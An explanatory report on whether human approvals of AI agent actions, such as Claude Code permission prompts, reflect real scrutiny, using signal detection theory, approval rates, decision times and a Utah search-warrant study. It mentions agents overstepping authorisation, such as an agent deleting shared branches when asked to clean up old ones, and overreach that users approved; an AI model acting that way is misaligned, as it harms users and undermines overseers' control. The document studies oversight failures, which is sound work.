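# Measuring whether human approvals of AI agent actions reflect real scrutiny

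## What does it mean for an approval to reflect scrutiny?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by taking actions such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or operating other software. Many agents stop before some of these actions and ask a person, the reviewer, to allow or refuse them. The reviewer is often the developer at the terminal. Each prompt is an approval request, and the requests that a reviewer or team has to decide make up an approval queue.

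Companies and lawmakers rely on human approval as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, object that having an overseer does not guarantee reliable oversight. An approval protects people only if the reviewer would have refused a bad action. Organisations usually have a record of how reviewers responded to the actions that came up, which does not necessarily show whether they would have refused a bad one.

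### One request, from command to log entry

Claude Code, made by Anthropic, is a coding agent that works in a developer's terminal. When a developer asks it to fix a bug, it might edit a file and then propose to run the project's tests with the command `npm test`. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Manual mode Claude Code pauses and displays a short description ("Run the test suite"), the command, and the question "Do you want to proceed?" The developer can choose from four options: Yes; Yes, with no further questions about commands of this form; Yes, with a switch to "auto mode", in which an automated check decides in the developer's place; or No. A plain Yes runs the command once. A No normally stops the agent's turn, unless the developer adds a comment explaining the reason, in which case the agent continues working. Auto mode has been the default on several of Anthropic's plans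 since August 2026, but the company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

If the organisation exports Claude Code's activity data, the click leaves a "tool decision" event. According to Anthropic's monitoring documentation, this entry holds a timestamp, the name of the tool, an identifier for the call, the decision ("accept") and its source ("user_temporary", which covers a one-time Yes), but no field shows whether the developer read the command. The entry includes the text of the command only if someone turns on a separate setting. The time that Claude Code spent waiting for the answer appears only in a trace that is off by default. Actions that ran automatically under a saved rule are also recorded as "accept", with a different source, so anyone who counts human approvals has to filter those out first.

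Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case, adapted from the company's internal incident log, in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (branches are parallel versions of a code base). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, matched them against a pattern and issued a command to delete the matches, although the user may have meant only the local copies. If that command had come up in a Manual-mode session, the reviewer would have seen it in the same kind of box as `npm test`, and a Yes would have left the same kind of entry.

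### The decision that nobody made

Scrutiny here means examining an action well enough that the decision would have been different if the action had been bad. A bad action is one the reviewer should refuse, given what it would do and what the user authorised. Rubber-stamping is approving an action without any examination that could have changed the decision. Both definitions depend on what the reviewer would have done with a different action, such as whether the developer who approved `npm test` would also have approved the branch deletion.

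Suppose two developers each decide 200 requests, all of them acceptable. One reads every command and thinks about its effects, while the other presses Enter whenever the box appears. Both decide every request correctly and produce 200 "accept" entries, so their approvals are indistinguishable. Including a bad action among the 200 approvals wouldn't help, because its entry would also show "accept" and nothing would mark it as bad. Identifying the bad actions requires knowledge from outside the log.

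The definition also rules out a reviewer who refuses everything. That person stops every bad action but would have refused a good one too, so the decision doesn't reflect any examination of the action. Scrutiny is also specific to a kind of error. A developer may reliably refuse a command that wipes a disk but approve one that uploads a password to the wrong server. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) therefore ties a reviewer's capability to a specified class of error, not to the job in general. Since the same person will catch a given error on some days and miss it on others, the useful measure is the share of bad actions of a certain kind that the reviewer would reject.

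### Four outcomes and the rates that follow from them

Every decided request falls into one of four cells.

| | Reviewer rejects | Reviewer approves |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is bad** | Detection (a "hit") | Miss |
| **Action is acceptable** | False alarm | Correct approval |

The detection rate is the share of bad actions that the reviewer rejects, and the miss rate is the share that the reviewer approves, so the two add up to one. The false-alarm rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer rejects. Prevalence is the share of all requests that are bad.

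The totals reveal little. For example, suppose Ana and Ben each decide 1,000 requests, of which 10 are bad (a prevalence of 1%).

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions rejected, of 10 | 8 | 1 |
| Acceptable actions rejected, of 990 | 20 | 27 |
| Approval rate | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| Detection rate | 80% | 10% |
| False-alarm rate | 2.0% | 2.7% |

Ana and Ben each approve 972 requests, a rate close to the 97% that Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports for real users. But Ana lets two bad actions through, while Ben lets nine through.

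Calculating how often users miss an agent's overreach requires counting the actions they refused as well as those they approved. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared several ways of setting an agent's permissions. In one condition, agents carried out 148 actions that went beyond what they should have done, and users had approved 133 of them. That 90% is not a miss rate, because the 148 include only actions that went ahead. It does show that most of the overreach in that condition happened with a user's approval rather than by bypassing the approval step.

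### Telling bad from acceptable, and being ready to refuse

A reviewer can raise their detection rate either by getting better at telling bad actions from acceptable ones or by refusing more of everything. Signal detection theory, a standard framework in the psychology of perception, separates the two. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, applied it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair AI outputs.

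Under the theory, each request gives the reviewer some impression of how suspicious it is. These impressions follow one bell curve for acceptable actions and another, with a higher average, for bad ones. The curves overlap because some harmless commands look suspicious and some harmful ones don't. The reviewer sets a threshold and rejects any request that seems more suspicious than that.

The measure of discrimination, d' ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. Nobody can observe the curves directly, but one can work the distance out from the two rates:

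d' = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: z(p) is the point that has a share p of the curve below it, in standard deviations from the middle. So z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(2.5%) is about −2. For Ana, d' is 0.84 − (−2.05), or 2.89. For Ben it is −1.28 − (−1.92), or 0.64. A reviewer who rejects bad and acceptable actions at the same rate has a d' of 0, whatever that rate is, which is the formal counterpart of the remark above about refusing everything. (At exactly 0% or 100%, z is infinite, and analysts have to apply a small correction. They will need it often with reviewers who have never rejected anything.)

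A reviewer's threshold can change while d' stays the same. In a numerical illustration by Gan and Gan, reviewers with a d' of 1.645 detect 50% of errors if they accept a false-alarm rate of 5%, and 78.9% if they accept 20%. A detection rate therefore means little without the false-alarm rate. *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems* (2023) explains that, in the theory, the best threshold depends on the gains and losses from the possible outcomes. For a developer with a deadline, a refusal delays the work immediately, while the damage from a bad approval is unlikely and may fall on someone else. Such a developer would probably set a high threshold for refusing, even if they could easily tell good actions from bad ones.

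The miss rate alone can mislead, as figures for an automated reviewer show. Anthropic reports that the fast first stage of the classifier behind auto mode missed 6.6% of 52 real dangerous actions and blocked 8.5% of ordinary ones. With a second, more careful stage added, misses rose to 17% while false alarms fell to 0.4%. By the formula above, d' rose from about 2.9 to about 3.6. The full system discriminates better and is also much less likely to block. Whether that is an improvement depends on how one weighs a missed danger against an interruption, which d' does not measure.

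The formula assumes that the two bell curves have the same width, which a tester should check. A precise estimate also requires many bad actions. Gan and Gan calculate that even with 100 bad and 100 clean cases, a d' of 1.645 has a standard error of about 0.25. Ana and Ben each saw ten bad actions in 1,000 requests, and a real queue may well contain fewer.

### Why scrutiny may fade

A reviewer who examined requests carefully in the first week may not do so in the tenth. The usual explanations are habituation, automation bias and the rarity of problems worth catching.

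Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. Computer security research found this, or something like it, long before there were agents. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) cites findings that few users pay attention to permission screens when they install software, and that people automatically accept a consent dialog if it resembles familiar boilerplate. Agent developers call a similar problem "approval fatigue". *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out that a run of quick approvals may come from habit, tiredness or pressure to deliver just as easily as from growing trust in the agent.

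Automation bias is the tendency of people using an imperfect decision aid to miss problems it fails to flag and to follow its wrong advice. According to the research that Gan and Gan review, experts show it too, and neither training nor instructions have prevented it. In an approval queue, the proposed command is a form of advice, and it often comes with a reassuring description. Anthropic removes the agent's descriptions from what its automated classifier reads, so that the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision, but the human reviewer sees the description along with the command. However, *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) finds mixed evidence on human oversight, including cases in which operators caught a system's errors.

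People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is known as the low-prevalence effect. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of images with a target fell from 50% to 1%. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists radiologists and airport screeners among those affected. Researchers disagree about the cause. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse it in terms of shifts in the threshold for reporting a target, whereas Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of it to mind wandering, based on an experiment with 60 people. Measurements could help distinguish the two, because a higher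 threshold lowers both detections and false alarms and leaves d' unchanged, while mind wandering should lower d'. All of this evidence comes from people searching images, so expecting the same from people reading commands is an extrapolation, though a natural one.

### Looking, understanding, catching

Evidence of scrutiny can come from the process (whether the reviewer looked), comprehension (whether they understood what they saw) and the outcome (whether they rejected a bad action).

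A reviewer can give a prompt their full attention and still not understand what they are allowing. For example, the command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Most approval prompts in production show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, separates whether the relevant cues are accessible from whether the person detects them. Both affect d', so a low score may be the fault of the prompt rather than the reviewer. A reviewer may also read the prompt, understand the risk and approve anyway because the release is due that evening.

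Decision times, interaction records (did the reviewer open the file before approving the change to it?) and direct observation of the checks all provide evidence about the process. Decision times can expose rubber-stamping when a reviewer decides faster than anyone could read, but a long pause may only mean that the reviewer was away. Comprehension is the hardest to measure from records. Someone has to ask the reviewer what the command would do, ideally before they decide, and being asked is likely to make them more careful than usual. An approval rate only counts decisions, so it measures none of the three directly.

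There are two main ways to measure the outcome of review. Re-review, a second, independent examination of approved actions, looks for real misses, but it may take a great many re-reviews to find one when bad actions are rare. The alternative is to place known-bad test requests, or seeded items, in the queue and count how many the reviewer rejects, as Anthropic has done with dangerous commands. The share rejected is the detection rate, but only for the kinds of bad action the tester thought to plant. The tester has to measure the false-alarm rate on the acceptable requests in the same queue.

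## What can an approval rate or a pattern of rejections show?

The approval rate is the easiest measure to get because it only requires counting the decisions in the log. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code users accept 93% of permission prompts. In August, it put the figure at 97% and contrasted this with users' 39% rejection rate for plans that Claude presents for approval.

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many users are "clicking through reflexively". It also concedes that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, which could also explain the high rate. If almost no commands should be refused, a reviewer who reads every prompt in full will still approve almost all of them.

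Users reject plans 13 times as often as individual actions (39% versus 3%), so they clearly don't approve everything Claude Code shows them. But a plan gives them more to disagree with. A developer may send one back because it is overcomplicated or leaves out part of the task, and once they have agreed on a plan, most of the commands that carry it out should be acceptable. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. The most common reasons they gave for stepping in were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. The gap in rejection rates may therefore mean only that people disagree with approaches more often than they see danger in single commands.

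### What enters the count

An approval rate also depends on which actions produce a prompt. According to Anthropic's *permission modes* documentation page, Claude Code in Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. Suppose a reviewer refuses 30 of 1,000 requests, an approval rate of 97%. If the tool also asked about 1,000 harmless file reads, and the reviewer approved them all, the rate would rise to 98.5%. If the reviewer instead set a rule letting 500 harmless commands from the original 1,000 requests run without asking, the rate would fall to 94%. The reviewer could give the remaining requests the same scrutiny in all three cases.

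Rules that let an agent act without asking are common. Anthropic found in June 2026 that 49.5% of active command-line users had created one for shell commands, and that 25% of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission prompts. A rule that allows any Python script to run is a far more consequential approval than a Yes to a single prompt, but the actions it allows run without a prompt, so a count of answered prompts omits them.

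This makes the rise from 93% to 97% hard to interpret. Users may have become less careful, but Claude may also have proposed fewer objectionable actions, or the users and their tasks may have changed. More rules for harmless commands would by themselves have lowered the rate.

### Two reviewers with the same rate

The approval rate depends on three quantities: the prevalence p, the false-alarm rate f and the detection rate h.

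approval rate = (1 − p)(1 − f) + p(1 − h)

The first product is the share of requests that are acceptable and approved, and the second is the share that are bad and approved. If one request in 1,000 is bad (p = 0.1%), a reviewer who rejects every bad request and 2.9% of the acceptable ones has an approval rate of 0.999 × 0.971, or 97.0%. A reviewer who rejects 2.9% of all requests at random has an approval rate of 97.1%.

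In 10,000 requests, that is the difference between 300 rejections and 290. The perfect reviewer stops all ten bad actions, while the blind one stops fewer than one on average. Distinguishing them reliably by their rejection rates would require about 250,000 decisions from each. One would also need to know that their false-alarm rates were equal, because a difference of 0.1 percentage points in f would produce the same gap.

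The 97% approval rate could therefore result from excellent scrutiny or from none. It is also an average over many people. If a fifth of reviewers never refused anything and the rest refused 3.75% of requests, the overall approval rate would still be 97%. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 20.6% of the practitioners asked about permissions said they approve by default, so such a mixture is plausible. Anthropic's suspicion may well be right, but its experiment with planted dangerous commands supports that suspicion much better than the approval rate does.

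### When the rate proves that bad actions got through

The rate becomes informative when bad requests outnumber rejections. The same formula, written for rejections, is:

rejection rate = (1 − p)f + ph

Since the false alarms can't be negative, ph can't exceed the rejection rate. So the detection rate h is at most the rejection rate divided by p.

Suppose 5% of requests are bad and a reviewer rejects 3% of all requests. In a queue of 1,000, there are 50 bad actions and 30 rejections. Even if every rejection is correct, the reviewer approves 20 bad actions, so the detection rate h is at most 60%. False alarms lower that limit. If the reviewer also rejects 1% of acceptable actions, about 10 of the 30 rejections are false alarms, and h is about 41%.

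Claude Code's 97% approval rate would prove that users approved bad actions only if more than 3% of the prompts were for bad actions. The available evidence suggests a lower figure. The full classifier behind auto mode blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 real actions taken by Anthropic employees' agents. If that figure includes every block, and the classifier catches 83% of bad actions, as in the test described earlier, then at most about 0.5% of the 10,000 were bad. This is a rough guide at best, because many of an agent's actions are harmless reads that never trigger a prompt, so bad actions could be more common among those that do. Anthropic's employees also may not be typical users.

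The bound is more useful for parts of the queue where bad actions are more common, such as changes to production systems. If re-review found that 10% of those requests were bad and the reviewer had rejected 4%, the reviewer caught at most 40% of the bad ones. The share of bad requests, p, has to come from a source outside the log, such as re-review.

### Where the rejections fall

Two reviewers may reject the same number of requests but refuse very different things. Suppose Carla and Dan each review the same 1,000 requests, 100 of which the organisation classes as high-risk because they delete data, use credentials or change production systems. Carla rejects 3 of the high-risk requests and 27 of the other 900, which is 3% of each group. Dan rejects 25 of the high-risk requests and 5 of the others. Both have an approval rate of 97%, but only Dan's rejections show that the decisions depend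 on what the agent is asking to do.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 76.6% of respondents said they check requests to write, delete or raise privileges more carefully, and 56.1% said they would never grant root or sudo access, which gives a program full control of the machine. An organisation could test the second claim by searching its log for approved sudo commands, if the log includes the text of commands.

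The results are less reassuring in the survey by Wu and colleagues, which asked how often developers approve seven types of action without close review. The share who answered "often" or "very often" ranged from 21% for reading secrets and other sensitive files to 36% for access to the internet and other outside services. So developers report more care where the stakes are higher, but the difference is fairly small. Those who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving without close review more often than the others for six of the seven types. These are self-reports, and respondents decided for themselves what counted as "close review".

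Even a log in which rejections rise steeply with risk is weak evidence of scrutiny. A reviewer could produce that pattern by rejecting anything that contains "sudo" or "rm" (which deletes files) and approving the rest unread. That reviewer would approve dangerous actions that look ordinary, such as a `python3 setup.py` command that runs malicious code. In a breakdown by risk level, that approval would look like a correct decision about a low-risk request.

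### Rejections that become rarer

Mitchell and colleagues propose monitoring "override signatures", or how acceptance shifts with fatigue, an idea they take from research on clinicians who receive repeated computer alerts. For AI agents, this would mean tracking whether a reviewer disagrees with the agent less often over time or as the work becomes more complex. They suggest that such a decline may indicate growing acquiescence rather than a better agent.

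These two are hard to tell apart. Within a session, an agent may stop proposing what the user dislikes after being corrected, and later requests may repeat commands that the user has already examined. Sessions that go badly may also end early, so the long ones would contain a disproportionate share of good work. Over months, newer models may make fewer mistakes, so the rising approval of agents' code is ambiguous too.

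An analyst can narrow down the causes of a falling rejection rate by comparing requests of the same kind at different points in a session, so that a change in the mix of commands isn't mistaken for a change in the reviewer. A team that shares a queue can also shuffle the order in which requests arrive. If rejections decline over an afternoon and recover after a rest, fatigue is a better explanation than an improving agent, because the reviewer's rest doesn't make the agent worse. Even then, the reviewer may be raising fewer false alarms, catching fewer real problems or both, and an analyst can't tell which from the rejection rate alone.

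People probably become somewhat less careful about permission requests over time. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 33.6% of respondents said they had, and one interviewee clicks through repeated prompts without looking closely.

### Long runs of approvals

Chance can easily produce a run of 100 approvals, so such a run doesn't prove rubber-stamping. A reviewer who rejects 3% of requests, each independently of the others, has a 5% chance of approving any given 100 in a row. Over 2,000 requests, that reviewer's longest run of approvals would typically be around 150.

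How strongly a run of consecutive approvals suggests poor scrutiny also depends on how common bad actions are. Take a reviewer who detects 80% of bad actions and never raises a false alarm. If 5% of requests are bad, this reviewer has less than a 2% chance of approving 100 in a row, so such a run would be good evidence that the detection rate is below 80%. If 0.1% are bad, the chance is 92%, and the run is almost no evidence of a lower rate.

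A reviewer who has approved 1,000 actions in a row probably has a false-alarm rate below about 0.3%. To also detect 80% of bad actions, the reviewer would need a d' of about 3.6, which is roughly what Anthropic's two-stage classifier achieved on its test cases. A few experts may be that good with familiar commands, but most reviewers with such a record have more likely set a very high threshold for refusing, or stopped looking.

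Some permission systems learn from past decisions what the user wants to allow. *Let the Agent Do It?* advises against treating repeated approvals as stable preferences. A tool that ignored this advice could grant a standing permission based on approvals the user gave while tired.

### Comparing reviewers

Comparisons between developers at their own terminals are hard to interpret because each gives the agent different tasks and instructions. A developer who refuses 1% of requests may be careless, or may have written clearer instructions than a colleague who refuses 5%. Developers' answers about how they work are also hard to interpret. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 70% of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. Knowing about incidents seems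 unlikely to make people careless. The association remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavier users might both hear of more problems and approve more.

Assigning requests to reviewers at random is the cleaner method, because each reviewer then gets about the same mix and differences between their rejection rates reflect the reviewers. With 1,000 requests each, a gap between 1% and 3% would be unlikely to arise by chance. It would show that the two reviewers apply different standards, but not whose is better, since the one who rejects more may be catching bad actions or raising false alarms. Equal rates don't guarantee equal scrutiny either, as Ana and Ben showed.

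An organisation also cannot safely rely on a reviewer's reputation for care in other work. Of the developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers. Wu and colleagues found that this difference was not statistically significant.

### Reasons for refusing

A rejection is better evidence of scrutiny when the reviewer explains it. An overseer who is suspicious of everything will reject some errors by accident, so *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study that used language models rather than people as overseers, counts a rejection as a "right-reason hit" only if it names the actual error. The study also sorts the reasons given for rejecting correct recommendations, for example separating those that cite real contrary evidence from those that object only because something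 was not confirmed.

The same approach would work for people. If a reviewer rejects the branch deletion from the first section and writes "this also deletes the shared copies", they have evidently understood the command. Writing "looks risky" doesn't show this, because it could apply to almost any command.

Reviewers' reasons also reveal refusals that the four-cell table misclassifies. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the deletion is justified, prefers to delete it personally. This refusal counts as a false alarm in the table because the action was acceptable, even though the reviewer examined the request closely. Other refusals have nothing to do with safety. But reviewers usually explain only their refusals, so the 97% of requests they approve remain unexplained.

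### Does approving fewer prompts by hand mean less oversight?

People can supervise an agent without answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude run with fully automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and that this share exceeded 40% by 750 sessions. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions (a turn is a stretch of work between the user's messages).

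Anthropic concludes that experienced users aren't necessarily giving up oversight. In its view, they move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in, and effective oversight depends on being in a position to intervene when needed. The rise in interruptions is evidence against the idea that people simply stop paying attention as they get used to the tool.

Anthropic's data are weaker evidence that experienced users catch bad actions. Anthropic acknowledges that these users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input, and that the default settings steer new users towards approving actions by hand. The data cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication in February averaged about five a day. These heavy users may have differed from other users from the start.

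In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, hanging or excessive (17%). Anthropic lists five reasons, and none is that Claude was about to do something dangerous, although some of the corrections may have prevented harm. Wu and colleagues found no sign that developers who give agents more autonomy compensate with other safeguards. When the agent did ask for approval, these developers tended to approve more actions without close review.

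Whether interrupting an agent can replace refusing approval depends largely on whether the action can be undone. A developer who sees an agent rewriting the wrong file can stop it and restore the old version, but interrupting an agent a minute after it has emailed a customer or leaked a password doesn't reverse the action. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public API, the service through which other companies use its models, appear irreversible, but in its sample of nearly a million actions that is about 8,000. To stop one of these, a person who has switched to automatic approval has to notice what the agent is about to do, without a prompt that makes it wait.

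## What can decision time and interaction records show?

An approval rate counts a Yes after two seconds the same as a Yes after two minutes. Timestamps can distinguish the two, but they are much better evidence of rubber-stamping than of scrutiny.

### What the clock measures

Time to decision runs from when an agent submits a request until the reviewer answers it. It consists of queue time, before the reviewer opens the request, and viewing time, from opening to answer. Active viewing time is the part of viewing time when the reviewer is paying attention to the request. Software can only estimate this, for example by stopping the clock when another window comes to the front, or when nobody has touched the mouse or keyboard for 30 seconds. The second rule would wrongly stop the clock on a reviewer who reads for longer than that without touching either.

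A system can separate queue time from viewing time only if it logs when the reviewer first opens the request. Utah's electronic search warrant system does this. A police officer submits an affidavit, a sworn statement of the facts, and a judge decides whether it shows probable cause for the search. The system logs, to the second, when the officer submitted the affidavit, when the judge first opened it and when the judge decided. De Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) used these records in *Unwarranted Warrants?* to study about 33,500 applications that went to 119 judges between March 2017 and January 2020. They argue that submission and decision times alone would have been useless, because they don't show when the judge began to read.

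Developers usually don't open a terminal prompt as a separate step. It appears in the session whether or not they are at the desk, so the waiting time that Claude Code can record includes both the time before they see the prompt and the time they spend viewing it. A long delay before someone merges an agent's code is ambiguous for the same reason.

Windows left open and idle can inflate even a true viewing time. The longest "review" in the Utah data lasted 181,774 minutes, or about 126 days. When the researchers removed 17 reviews of more than 60 hours, the mean fell from 22 minutes 45 seconds to 9 minutes 3 seconds. They therefore prefer the median, which was 3 minutes 3 seconds.

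Other problems make viewing times too short. A developer who has followed the agent's work in an editor may know what a command does before the prompt appears. Some Utah judges reported that the system had thrown them out in the middle of a review, which might have restarted the clock. The researchers found no sign of this but say their data probably wouldn't have shown it. Reviewing requests in batches can distort times in either direction. If a reviewer opens 20 requests in separate tabs, reads them all and then answers them in a row, times measured from the opening of each tab are too long, and times measured from the reviewer's return to it are too short.

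### How fast is too fast?

Suppose a request contains a command, the agent's explanation and a list of affected files, 120 words in total. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, combined 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute. At that speed, the request takes about 30 seconds to read. A reviewer who approved it after two seconds did not read it in full, unless they had seen the text before.

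The average is a poor cut-off because it would count every fast reader as careless. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute, so they would take 24 to 41 seconds to read this request. Brysbaert also reports older estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver of 450 words per minute for skimming and 650 for scanning for particular words. Education Progress' *Does reading speed matter?* puts the fastest confirmed reading with comprehension at about 800 words per minute, in a laboratory where the words appeared one after another in the same spot. Even at that speed the request takes nine seconds to read, so a nine-second floor would wrongly flag almost nobody, while still catching the two-second approval, which would require reading 3,600 words per minute.

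A reading floor can also be used to estimate an upper limit on the detection rate. At the laboratory speed, a reviewer reads 27 of the 120 words in two seconds, or 22%. If the words that reveal a danger were equally likely to be anywhere in the request, a reviewer who always answered in two seconds would see them at most 22% of the time. In practice, those words aren't spread evenly. A sensible reviewer may skip the agent's explanation and read the command, and two seconds may be enough for a ten-word command. The floor should therefore be based only on the words the reviewer needs for the decision.

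This makes the method useful for long requests but nearly useless for short ones like `npm test`, which anyone can read at a glance. Reading speeds for prose are also only a rough guide to commands, in which one wrong character can change what the agent deletes. Code is probably slower to read than prose. If so, a floor based on prose is too low and will miss some approvals made too quickly for the reviewer to have read the request.

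A long decision time does not show that the reviewer scrutinized the request, because they may have been away or may not have understood it. The share of approvals above the floor is therefore an upper limit on the share that reflect scrutiny, and the true share could be far lower.

### Rapid guessing in tests

Educational testing has a more developed version of this idea. When the result of a test doesn't matter to the people taking it, some of them answer questions faster than they could have read them, which researchers call rapid guessing. These answers turn out to be about as accurate as random ones. In 2005 Wise and Kong proposed a measure called response-time effort, which gives every question its own time threshold:

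response-time effort = answers that took at least the threshold time ÷ all questions

A person who spends at least the threshold time on 45 of 50 questions scores 90%. Unlike a questionnaire at the end of the test, this measure doesn't depend on people's honesty about how hard they tried, and it can show that someone gave up halfway through. Some researchers also treat unusually long times as a sign of disengagement, since the person may have been idle.

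Choosing the thresholds is difficult, because some guesses go undetected if they are too low, and quick, able people are misclassified as guessers if they are too high. One approach is to look at how the share of correct answers changes with response time and set the threshold where people start to do better than chance.

That approach would need changing for an approval queue. Someone who guesses among four answers is right 25% of the time, so guessing is easy to see in the scores. But if 1% of requests are bad, a reviewer who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time, so overall accuracy would be almost useless for setting the threshold. A tester would have to look at bad actions separately and find the decision time below which the reviewer rejects them no more often than acceptable ones (d' = 0). Re-review or seeded items could supply those bad actions. Without them, the tester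 has to rely on reading speed.

Suppose a reviewer decides 200 requests and approves 60 of them faster than the floor. The equivalent of response-time effort is 70%. If bad actions were equally common among the fast and slow decisions, the reviewer could catch at most 70% of them. But a developer who approves test commands quickly and slows down for deletions might also score 70% and catch everything that matters. It is better to calculate the score separately for each class of risk, because 70% would be more worrying for requests to delete data than for test runs.

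### Three minutes for a search warrant

The Utah study is a good precedent because the reviewers are trained, the text is long and the decision matters. The median approval took 2 minutes 50 seconds, and about a tenth of approvals took less than 57 seconds. The median affidavit for an approved warrant had 979 words, which would take an average adult just over four minutes to read.

Much of an affidavit is standard wording or a description of the officer's qualifications, which a judge could reasonably skip. De Figueiredo and colleagues therefore used a language model to isolate the facts of each case, which came to a median of 465 words. Reading them takes about two minutes at the average speed, so a judge with a typical approval time could have read the facts, but not the whole document. However, many approvals were too fast for the judge to have read even the facts, whether at the average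 speed or at 650 words per minute.

The Salt Lake Tribune (2018) reported that in 2017 one judge spent 26 seconds on a nine-page affidavit before allowing a search of a massage parlour. Court officials pointed out that a judge who decides quickly may be looking at a corrected version of an application they have already read, or at one of several warrants that repeat the same facts.

These explanations may account for particular cases, but not for the overall pattern. When the researchers restricted the data to first submissions, the median approval time rose by only three seconds. It fell slightly when they removed affidavits that closely resembled another one, and rose by 21 seconds when they left out drink-driving warrants, which tend to be short, formulaic and urgent.

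The researchers also examined 1,863 warrants that judges had approved within a minute, leaving out drink-driving cases and resubmissions. The affidavits were about as long as the others, with a median of 1,008 words. In one case a judge took 46 seconds to approve a no-knock night-time search based on nearly 2,700 words of detailed facts, a rate of about 3,500 words per minute.

Another judge took 39 seconds to approve a warrant with an obvious defect. The officer had apparently filled in the form wrongly, so the warrant allowed police to seize "a rose gold iPhone" with a clear case and a broken screen protector, without identifying its owner. The researchers think the error was probably harmless in practice, but someone reading the warrant would probably notice it.

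They found it when they read a random sample of 40 of these very fast approvals. They also read 231 approved warrants from the full set and found several with thin or overly broad justifications. The study is strong evidence that many judges didn't read everything, but it doesn't report separate error rates for fast and slow approvals, so it shows little about how many more bad warrants they approved as a result.

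The Utah Judiciary rejects the findings. It says it warned the researchers about inaccurate data and flawed methods almost a year before publication, and that judges average about 12 minutes per warrant by its own data, according to KSL NewsRadio's *Researchers question time spent approving search warrants. Utah Judiciary disagrees with conclusions* (2026). If that average is a mean, it doesn't necessarily contradict a median of three minutes. A few very long reviews, or windows that judges left open, can raise a mean substantially, and the study's own mean was nine minutes even without the most extreme cases.

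### Does time rise with complexity?

A reviewer who reads each request should usually take longer on longer ones. If a reviewer spends the same time viewing a one-line command and a 300-line script, they are probably not reading the script.

In Utah, the correlation between the length of an affidavit and the time a judge took to approve it was 0.069, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. It was 0.066 when only the length of the facts was counted. De Figueiredo and colleagues take this as a sign that length made no meaningful difference to the time judges spent, at least before accounting for other factors. But this type of correlation is sensitive to extreme values, and the data still included approvals that apparently took up to 43 hours. If judges left even a few windows open and forgot about them, the recorded times could hide a real relationship.

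Their figures by type of crime suggest there was one. The table covers only warrants that concerned a single type of crime and leaves out drug warrants, of which there were just 31. The last column is only a rough guide to speed because it divides the median length by the median time.

| Type of crime | Median length (words) | Median approval time | Words per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Motor vehicle | 659 | 1:58 | 335 |
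| Property | 1,149 | 3:22 | 341 |
| Violent | 1,190 | 3:17 | 362 |
| Other | 1,403 | 3:25 | 411 |
| Vice and morals | 1,416 | 3:49 | 371 |

Affidavits of the longest type are about twice as long as those of the shortest, and judges took about twice as long to review them. The reading speeds are above the range for most adults but not impossible. This comparison looks more favorable to the judges than the correlation does, but it doesn't show whether they spent more time on longer affidavits within each type.

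In the researchers' preferred statistical model, which adjusts for the type of warrant, the judge's background and other factors, review time also rose with length, by about one minute for every 600 additional words. That rate is close to Carver's estimate for scanning, so judges may have been searching the extra text for key points rather than reading it.

An analyst could sort the requests in an approval queue into bands by length or risk and compare median viewing times. The analyst could also compare requests that look alike but do different things, such as a command that deletes a temporary folder and one that deletes a shared folder. More time on the second would suggest that the reviewer noticed the difference. Equal times would be harder to interpret, because an experienced developer might notice the difference immediately.

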